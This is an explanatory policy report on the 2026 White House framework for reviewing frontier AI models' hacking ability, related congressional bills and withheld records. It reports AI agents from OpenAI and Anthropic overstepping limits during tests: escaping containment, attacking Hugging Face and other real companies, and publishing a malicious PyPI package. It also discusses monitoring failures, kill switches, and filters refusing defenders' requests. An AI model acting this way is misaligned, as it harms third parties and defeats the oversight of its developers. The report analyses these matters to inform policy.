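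Criticism came from the left and the right, including from members of Congress. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden.

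Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the tests, but "no good reason to hide how the program works."

A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do badly on them and stay under the threshold. The questions might also show foreign governments which kinds of attack worry the NSA. Publishing how a developer applies, how long each stage takes or how officials choose trusted partners creates neither danger. The fact that the framework is still evolving is also a weak argument for secrecy, because agencies regularly publish draft rules and revise them.

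#### Whether secrecy helps the largest companies

On September 9 more than two dozen organisations asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, whose signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The signatories argued that secrecy could entrench the most powerful developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) made the same case that day, noting that the big companies were the ones that had read the rules.

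Companies that know the rules can plan a release around them. A smaller developer has to decide whether to volunteer for a review whose terms it hasn't seen. Semafor reported industry concerns that uninvited firms would stay out for that reason. The large companies also had a chance to influence the draft. If customers come to treat a government review as a mark of quality, a firm that doesn't know how to get one is at a disadvantage.

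On the other side, the review mainly burdens the companies with the most capable models. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework and so avoid the delay. But those companies can't be sure they are outside it, because the threshold is secret. If the procedure were published, they would at least know whom to ask.

The size of the advantage depends on how the government uses its say over trusted partners. Early access to a model that finds software flaws is valuable to a security firm or a bank, so officials who help decide which customers get it influence competition among those customers as well as among AI developers. The Center for American Progress imagined an administration giving early access to one political party and not the other. No evidence of such favouritism has appeared, but without published criteria outsiders would struggle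 to detect it.

### What the records lawsuit revealed

Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7. On September 1, it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says the group acted because the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could have them first, with no oversight from Congress or the public.

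The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government still declined to produce the key documents. On October 30 the government sent a letter withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarised the accompanying index, which described each record.

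The index, which is the best official evidence about the framework so far, lists a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The date supports the White House's statement that it met the August 1 deadline and makes it more likely that the companies saw a finished text. Seven pages is short for a document that has to cover eligibility, security, intellectual property and the choice of partners, which may be why some attendees left with little guidance.

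In another 28 records, all emails except one Commerce Department letter, the government told AI developers which trusted partners it had cleared for early access to a covered model. The records date from June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6, to September 17. So officials were carrying out this part of the process more than five weeks before the framework was finished, and they continued afterwards. This fits Semafor's report that the framework would mirror reviews already under way.

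In explaining why it withheld these records, the government wrote that the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. Developers therefore appear to propose their own customers, whom officials then approve. This would give developers considerable influence over who gets early access, though the index doesn't show how often officials reject a customer.

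The last record is a draft of an executive order on AI security dated May 24, three days after Trump cancelled the first signing. In it, the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel discuss legal authority. The government cited this draft as its only record on the legal basis for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. If the search was thorough, the agencies had no separate legal analysis of the finished framework, which would be less surprising for a voluntary scheme than for a mandatory one.

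To withhold the framework itself, the government cited exemptions based on national security, a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, and the confidentiality of internal deliberations and legal advice. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, so its use is hard to reconcile with the August 3 remark about unclassified material and with the next day's meeting, where officials went over the framework with staff from more than ten companies. Officials may have classified the text later, or described it at the meeting without handing it over. The claim about deliberations also looks weaker for a finished framework than for a draft.

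Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by November 6. The letter does not disclose what the framework requires, which companies take part or which models it has covered. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, raised several of the same questions on October 13, including whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. That matters to the UK's AISI, which tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and would need similar access to test later models before they come out.

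## How members of Congress responded

Congressional committees were already hearing about AI models' hacking ability in April. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave House Homeland Security Committee staff a classified briefing on their new models and their implications for critical infrastructure security, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. OpenAI said it had also briefed other House and Senate committees that week, as well as the White House. After another briefing around that time, on models that people had manipulated into ignoring their safeguards, Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said Congress was "light years behind".

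Those briefings were largely about what people might do with the models, but nobody had told OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face. In the two weeks between OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 and the August meeting, members introduced two bills on advanced AI and sent letters to OpenAI and the administration. Members who cited the intrusion mostly treated it as a failure to control the models and said less about the models' hacking ability.

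### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23. The bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. Developers would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it.

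If the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) found that such an incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. It would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A developer could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. The fine for defying an order could reach $20 million a day.

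The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), presented the bill as a remedy for the problems caused by two incidents. These were the Hugging Face intrusion and the Commerce Department's use of export law against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

The sponsors drafted the bill before the intrusion became public. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in and eight days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. The news may have hastened the bill's introduction, and it helped the sponsors promote the bill.

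#### Whether the bill would cover the two incidents

The bill fits neither incident well. Its definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were taking a test. DHS could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that agents operating on another company's servers were not in one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a good argument that the exception applied.

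The bill also covers only developers that offer the model in question to others. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had never offered to customers.

In Anthropic's case, the government had acted over a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. The bill lists four kinds of covered incident: interference with a shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, a model hiding its actions from monitoring, and loss of control. A weak safeguard probably fits none of these. If so, DHS could not have acted, but the Commerce Department would still have had the export powers it used.

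Lieu's argument about procedure is stronger. In an August 14 opinion piece, he wrote that Washington had improvised with a trade law that offered no options between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. His bill provides intermediate steps, but only after a covered incident.

The intrusions are also weak evidence that developers need a kill switch. OpenAI was able to stop its agents, but it didn't learn that they had broken into Hugging Face until July 20, nine days after the break-in began. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of an alert. In both cases the delay came from poor monitoring, and the bill doesn't require monitoring. A shutdown requirement makes more sense as preparation for models that resist being switched off, and Lieu made that argument too.

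### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day, with four co-sponsors. It grew out of a broader proposal the two had published on June 4, almost seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026)). The final text is dated July 22, so the sponsors had at most a day to revise it after the disclosure.

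Only one of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, mentioned the intrusion in the announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). She said it was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

The bill's requirements increase with a developer's size, as the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains. All developers of frontier models would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they were following it. The largest would need a licensed verifier with access to their unredacted records. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic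 risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers it covers | Those earning at least $500 million a year from a model that took over $100 million of computing to develop | Those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or started to |
| When officials can step in | After a covered incident | When a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
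| Unreleased models | Apparently not covered | Covered, including use inside the company |
| Incidents during tests | Excluded | Excluded only for deception that the test was designed to provoke |
| Who gives the order | DHS | Commerce Department |
| How long an order lasts | No limit stated | 45 days if provisional, 90 if final, renewable |

The *FRONTIER Act* covers the intrusions better, although its sponsors relied on them less. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes "loss of control" of a model and makes no general exception for tests (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face case under the bill, but it could have disputed this because the bill doesn't define loss of control.

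Emergency orders would be harder to justify. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The damage at Hugging Face was far below that threshold, so officials would have had to argue that the same behaviour could do far more harm next time.

The bill would also make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could request a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could also challenge the order in court. These rules would make another directive like the one against Anthropic much harder to issue, unless officials gave a different reason for it.

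One weakness is that officials could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing, those models could fall outside the law. The June order avoids this problem by measuring hacking ability directly.

### The request for a briefing from Sam Altman

The letter making this request came from Ogles, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection, and Delia Ramirez of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat. Rozen, reporting for Reuters, attributed the request to the House's "cybersecurity committee", while The Next Web attributed it to the full Homeland Security Committee.

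The members dated the letter July 31 and announced it on August 3, the day before the White House meeting. They wrote that they were concerned that OpenAI's models had overcome their controls and that OpenAI had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They also raised Hugging Face's trouble with safety filters that block defenders. They did not mention Anthropic's intrusions, which the company had disclosed the day before.

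Ogles and Ramirez wanted the briefing "as soon as possible", according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). Neither they nor OpenAI appears to have announced that it took place. The lack of an announcement doesn't mean Altman refused, since OpenAI's April briefing was classified and became public only through a press report.

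### The letter from five Democratic senators

Also on August 3, Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to six senior officials, including the three in charge of the framework. The senators called the Hugging Face intrusion a "dramatic example" of the risks of advanced models and wrote that the government could not be passive (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). Like Ogles and Ramirez, they did not mention Anthropic's intrusions.

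They mainly complained that the rules were unpredictable. They objected to the sudden restrictions on Anthropic's models in June and to the limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and argued that customers who couldn't rely on American models would turn to Chinese ones. They asked Congress and the administration to agree on a public framework in law.

The senators made nine requests to the administration and asked for a reply within 30 days. They wanted to know what standards officials used to judge a model dangerous, which laws allowed them to restrict it, which agencies made the decision and how a company could appeal. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated flaw in a model's safeguards from an unacceptable capability. None of the requests was about how developers contain or monitor models during tests. The administration does not appear to have replied publicly.

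The senators criticized the administration for being too passive over Hugging Face and for overstepping with Anthropic, as CyberScoop noted, but almost all of the requests in their letter were about the administration's overstepping with Anthropic.

Their argument about China is also open to question. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gioino that companies choose Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt, though he agreed that the administration's unpredictability made the problem worse (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*).

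The senators also suggested that government pressure was leading AI companies to make their models too cautious, and cited Hugging Face's trouble in getting help. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Claude Opus and Fable blocked the company's requests. Anthropic had agreed to strengthen Fable 5's filters while the export controls were in force, so government pressure may explain Fable's refusals. That explanation is less likely for Opus, which the controls did not cover.

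### What kind of law each concern calls for

Lawmakers worried about hacking ability would want officials to test models before release and limit who can use the most dangerous ones, as the June order does. Those worried about loss of control would want developers to contain and monitor models during development and testing, and to report failures. Those worried about unclear rules would want published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal, whatever danger the rules address.

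Lieu and Moran were mainly concerned with control, though they also cited the hacking ability of Anthropic's models. Ogles and Ramirez asked about containment and monitoring. Houchin wanted incidents made public, and the senators wanted clear rules. None of them called for more tests of hacking ability in response to the intrusions.

The day after the meeting, Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, citing the intrusions by both companies' models and asking about federal oversight of unreleased models (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). The letter raised the issue of loss of control during development, which the framework does little about because officials want to review models as close as possible to release. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging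 Face attack.

Other members wanted more information first. On August 10, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led 28 members in demanding the records of the attack from OpenAI (Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026)). He also wrote to Anthropic. Both companies replied, but on September 2 Casar's office said that neither had been open enough and that OpenAI had not released the logs. By then, OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research read many of the logs. Casar's party was in the minority, so he could not force OpenAI to give them to Congress.

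### Where the bills stand in December

Neither House bill has become law. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed only the bill's introduction and its referral to two committees the same day. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by September 17. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without consensus and a president still opposed to regulation.

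In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a bill for an AI kill switch that companies would control instead of the government. He planned to ask the Senate on September 16 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Kennedy told Everett and Gold that passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections and probably in the weeks after them (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026). Josh Hawley also proposed a safety bill, and Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). The Senate had not scheduled a vote on any of the three proposals.

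The November elections gave Democrats control of the House starting in January. On November 18 House Democrats chose Lieu as caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. His bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and he wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors are still revising it. The July version would stop states from imposing new requirements on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. An outline that Trahan published on November 19 would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. She had not published a new version of the bill by the end of November. Lieu, who opposes using federal rules to cap what states can do, is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.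 Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress hasn't passed when the new members take office in January.

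## Did the intrusions turn the White House's attention to hacking?

The administration had chosen hacking as its subject in the spring, before any company disclosed an intrusion. News reports in early August often mentioned the intrusions and the White House framework together, which could suggest that one had led to the other, but most did not claim this. There is better evidence that the disclosures made officials hurry or changed what they discussed.

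### What the press wrote on August 3 and 4

Reuters reported that the tests and the meeting followed the companies' disclosures, but did not say that the disclosures caused them. On August 3, Rozen wrote that the administration had finalised its tests of hacking ability "days after" OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the breaches. An updated version, *Meta, Anthropic invited to meet with Trump officials about AI safety testing*, instead used "days after" for the planned meeting. The next day, Rozen (2026), in *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump White House*, wrote that the meeting "follows disclosures" from the two companies. The headline that day linked them more loosely, placing the meeting "amid rogue AI agent fallout". All three versions say that the plan for the tests dated from June.

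The German public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk made a different claim in the headline of *US-Regierung will mit Tech-Konzernen über KI-Sicherheitsvorfälle sprechen* (2026), that the US government wanted to talk to tech companies about AI security incidents. The headline presents the intrusions as the subject of the meeting without claiming that they led to the framework. The German outlet ntv came closer to claiming a cause in *US-Regierung plant nach KI-Hackerangriffen freiwillige Sicherheitstests* (2026), which described the government as planning voluntary tests "after" the AI hacking attacks, although the planning was already months old.

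Only The Next Web asserted a link outright. "The timing is not a coincidence," it wrote in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, adding without a source that the push had "sharpened" after the incidents. The same article traces the framework, its deadline and its voluntary form to the June order, so it is in effect claiming that the intrusions gave new force to an existing plan.

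Other outlets distinguished more clearly between the intrusions and the White House's earlier work. Bloomberg, in a report that ChinaTechNews republished as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026), wrote that the administration's work had accelerated in April, after Anthropic's warning about Mythos, and that the disclosures were "adding urgency". Wu (2026), writing for China's state news agency in *热点问答丨白宫为何召集美国人工智能企业开会*, likewise traced the meeting to the June order and wrote that the incidents had underlined the urgency of dealing with cybersecurity. Mitchell, however, gave the Hugging Face attack as an example of the risks the order was meant to address, although Trump had signed the order more than five weeks before the attack.

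### The dates

Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by May 5 the White House was already preparing to act as a gatekeeper for powerful models. Axios attributed the change to models that could find security flaws very quickly, beginning with Mythos. On May 19 the Office of the National Cyber Director, which later hosted the August meeting, briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies on a planned order to have intelligence agencies review models before release (Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026)). By May 21, Bloomberg's *Trump Set to Sign AI Cybersecurity Directive as Soon as Thursday* (2026) had outlined the voluntary tests.

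Trump signed the order on June 2, seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. It required officials to measure "advanced cyber capabilities", so the disclosures can't be why the framework focuses on hacking.

Some of the intrusions happened before the order, the earliest in January. But neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew of Anthropic's cases until late July, so officials could not have been responding to them. An OpenAI team had noticed an agent's forbidden internet access in late May, but there is no sign that the White House heard about it.

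The order's August 1 deadline also explains the timing that Reuters reported, because officials would have finished "days after" any event in late July. Even without the intrusions, one would expect a meeting with the companies in the first week of August.

### Whether the disclosures added urgency

The disclosures got the administration's attention. The White House said it was monitoring OpenAI's case, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, received a briefing, according to a news report that Rep. Lieu's office republished. When a reporter asked Trump about the breaches on July 29, he said the administration was "looking at controls" (Sen, 2026, *Trump Considers AI Controls After OpenAI Breach*).

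In the same exchange Trump said, "I don't want to restrict them from doing great work here," and warned against coming second to China (The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls* (2026)). He had given the same reason in May for cancelling the first signing, so the intrusions had not obviously changed his mind. He also faced other pressure that week. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue* (2026) mentions a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, called for tools to buy time against emerging risks.

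The best apparent evidence that the intrusion changed the agenda is Sam Altman's visit to the White House in the last week of July, though OpenAI told Rozen that he had gone to discuss the voluntary tests and the company's upcoming models. OpenAI had an interest in playing down the intrusion, and the White House published no account of the visit, so the two sides may have discussed it more than OpenAI said. Altman also met four senators on July 29. He said that he had discussed the hack with them "a little bit" and that OpenAI had taken part in several other meetings about it.

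The official statements do not mention the intrusions. On August 3 a White House official described the framework as the one "outlined in the June 2nd executive order". According to The Information, the invitation gave the purpose of the meeting as the framework's next steps and an unspecified related event. Four sources told Rozen beforehand that the meeting would focus on measuring hacking ability. Accounts in Axios and from Mitchell, based on people familiar with the discussions, cover open-weight models, secrecy and the timing of submissions, but not the intrusions. Somebody may well have raised the intrusions at the meeting, but if they had been the main item, as Deutschlandfunk's headline implied, one of these sources would probably have said so.

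The administration had other reasons to hurry. OpenAI and Anthropic had complained about the inconsistent reviews of their models in June and wanted the framework to make the process more predictable. Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed an independent regulator partly in response to those complaints. New Chinese models were approaching American ones in performance, and Trump was due to host Xi Jinping in September.

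Nothing known about the framework suggests that the disclosures changed its text, though there was still time for them to do so. OpenAI's disclosure came 11 days before the deadline, and the companies were submitting edits to a draft in late July, according to Gioino. Officials reacting to the intrusions might have asked to see models earlier in development, or asked how companies contain models during tests. Instead, they encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to launch, which Nolan described as roughly the position in July. The framework may include something about containment that has not leaked.

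Two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, The Jerusalem Post reported that Democrats and some of Trump's conservative supporters were blaming his ties to the tech industry for his limited response. State officials acted more quickly. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI on August 3 to preserve its documents about the attack and suggested that it might have broken consumer protection laws, according to Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing*.

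### Whether the framework would have prevented the intrusions

A review could have prevented an intrusion only if the developer had submitted the model beforehand, the tests had exposed the fault, and somebody had acted on the result. The table applies these conditions to the better-documented cases, as if the framework had been in force all year.

| Case | Would officials have reviewed the model? | Would the review have come first? | Would a test of hacking ability have shown the fault? |
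|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: OpenAI's research model | No; OpenAI never meant to release it | No | Partly |
| Hugging Face: GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Only if it passed the secret threshold | Unknown; the intrusion has no published date | No |
| Claude Mythos 5, PyPI | Very probably | Unknown; the intrusion has no published date | No |
| Unreleased Claude model | Not at that stage | No | No |
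| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Not at that stage | No | No |
| Claude Mythos 5, AISI test | Very probably | Yes | No |

#### Hugging Face

Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. Under a framework built around release dates, a company would have no occasion to submit such a model. Nolan noted that many proposals for governing AI have overlooked companies' internal use of unreleased models. A week before the August meeting, Toner (2026), who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, also argued that the hack exposed "a huge blind spot in AI policy".

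The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which went through something close to a trial of the framework. Officials talked with OpenAI for weeks before it released the GPT-5.6 models to the public. Altman told CNBC on July 9 that the company had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Fortune (2026). The administration cleared the launch on July 8. OpenAI's test agents reached the internet that day, and three days later they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

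That review was informal, and Altman did not describe the changes. Officials were also deciding whether to let customers use the model, whereas the agents in July ran without its usual safeguards. But the reported framework would leave the same gap. A government finding that GPT-5.6 Sol was safe to sell, or even that it was extremely good at hacking, would not have fixed OpenAI's package server or made its staff act on the June alarm.

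#### Claude Opus 4.7

The fault in this case was that Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that its target was a real company. Its hacking ability did not set the case apart, since most leading models could have broken into the same site.

A test of hacking ability can even make this fault look like a strength. Suppose two models attempt the Brindle Freight exercise after the payroll server has gone down. One reports the failure and stops, while the other leaves the exercise, breaks into a real haulage company and returns a code that happens to match. A simple score would rank the second model higher. Only someone who read the transcript or checked which machines it had attacked would see that it had behaved much worse.

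Anthropic's intrusions happened during tests of this kind. The company and Irregular were already measuring how well Claude could hack, and for months they did not learn of the intrusions from the results. Similar tests by the government could easily miss the same behaviour. The intrusions were alarming because nobody had asked for them. The Next Web wrote that the government's tests would probe "the very behaviours" the agents had displayed, which is right only about skills such as finding and exploiting flaws.

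The order calls for measurements of a model's capability but does not require testing whether the model stays within its limits. The government's tests may record this too, but they are classified.

#### The malicious package on PyPI

The administration had worked more directly on Claude Mythos 5 than on any other model. Forlini reported that officials worked with Anthropic to strengthen security while the export controls were in force in June. A stronger filter addresses what people ask a model to do, but Mythos 5 came up with the PyPI attack itself, and publishing its package took persistence more than technical skill.

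The PyPI intrusion has no published date, so it may have happened before officials took an interest in the model. The AISI case happened after they had taken an interest. Mythos 5 attacked third parties during the British tests from July 25 to 28, almost four weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its controls.

Officials could have found the problem with a different test, such as Anthropic's later simulation of a broken hacking exercise. Mythos 5 did badly on that simulation, and a reviewer who saw the result shortly before release would have had good reason to ask for changes. That might still have been too late to prevent the PyPI case, because developers run their own hacking tests before a model is ready to submit.

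Government testing carries its own risk, because reviewers who want to measure a model's full hacking ability will probably ask for it with its safeguards off. AISI's agents attacked strangers, and AISI is also a government tester. The framework's reported rules on storage and access mainly protect the model from theft. They would help contain it only if they also cover what it can reach during a test.

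### The case for measuring hacking ability anyway

The measurements are still useful because a developer needs to know what a model can break to decide how strong its test environment should be. A laboratory similarly finds out how dangerous a virus is before choosing its precautions. If OpenAI had known that its models could find an unknown flaw in the package server, it would have had a strong reason to put a second barrier behind the server, as it later did.

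The June order leaves some room for this, because developers are supposed to be able to ask during development whether it covers a model. If it does, the company could choose to isolate the model more strictly, monitor it constantly and require staff to stop a run when an alarm sounds, though the order doesn't make a covered model subject to any of these measures.

Someone has to test the model to learn how much containment it needs, but that test needs containment too. Developers can start in their most secure environment and relax it only once they have the results. They can also test versions saved during training, so that a jump in ability doesn't surprise them. Both methods depend on testing early. Officials prefer to test nearly finished models, which makes the government's results more accurate, but those results arrive after most of the risky internal testing is over.

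The argument is strongest for Hugging Face, where the models had to defeat a barrier, but OpenAI already had evidence of hacking ability because agents had taken over the same server in June. In Anthropic's cases, the models had no barrier to defeat. A higher hacking score might have prompted somebody to check the connection, but Anthropic and Irregular already had enough reason to check it, since the models were told in the prompt that they were offline.

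The framework could also help potential targets, such as software makers and companies like Hugging Face. If they became trusted partners, they could use a new model to look for flaws in their own systems before its wide release. That might have closed some of the routes the agents took. It would not help against agents running on a model that its developer never submits.

### Trump's September remarks and the companies' commitments

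Six weeks after the August meeting, Trump was still playing down the danger. Deutschlandfunk's *US-Präsident Trump weist Sicherheitsbedenken zu Künstlicher Intelligenz zurück* (2026) reported on September 13 that he had stressed American leadership in AI and rejected warnings about growing risks, while the big AI companies were pressing for slower development. Days earlier, Anthropic had published the assessment conceding that its models were partly to blame for their intrusions. On September 28, ntv's *Trump empfängt Anthropic-Chef Amodei im Weißen Haus* (2026) reported that incidents with out-of-control AI programs were mounting, but that Trump did not want to hear about possible dangers and opposed regulation.

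The next day, Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that leading AI executives had signed a set of voluntary commitments, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the companies expected to review risks internally, check their own controls, look for problems with the technology and bring in outside auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other".

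ntv's *Trump vereinbart mit Tech-Bossen "KI-Verfassung"* (2026) presented the accord as an attempt to calm Americans' distrust at a time of growing fear of losing control of AI. If that is right, the intrusions probably had more influence on the September accord than on the August framework. The contents point the same way. The framework measures hacking ability, which was the worry that Mythos raised in April, while the accord deals with companies' internal controls, which is where the summer's failures occurred.

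Audits of those controls could have helped. An auditor who checked whether Irregular's test machines could reach a public website would probably have found at least some of the open connections. An auditor who asked OpenAI how it had handled recent alarms would have learned that staff had let a test continue after an alarm in June. Auditors can make both checks without a theory of why models misbehave, even for models that a company never intends to release.

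It is unclear whether the accord requires anything like this, because the companies and the White House had not released the details when Scribner and colleagues reported on it. Zuckerberg's outline did not specify whether the audits cover hacking tests, how often they happen, who chooses the auditors or whether anyone outside the company sees the findings. It also matters whether the commitments cover contractors, since Irregular ran the tests in which Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models broke into outside systems. An annual audit might improve a company's procedures but would not stop a five-day attack, so companies would still need live monitoring.

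Another weakness of having the companies police one another is that they can act only on failures they hear about. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed its case publicly, but Google kept its own case quiet for months, and Zuckerberg's outline did not require companies to report such incidents.
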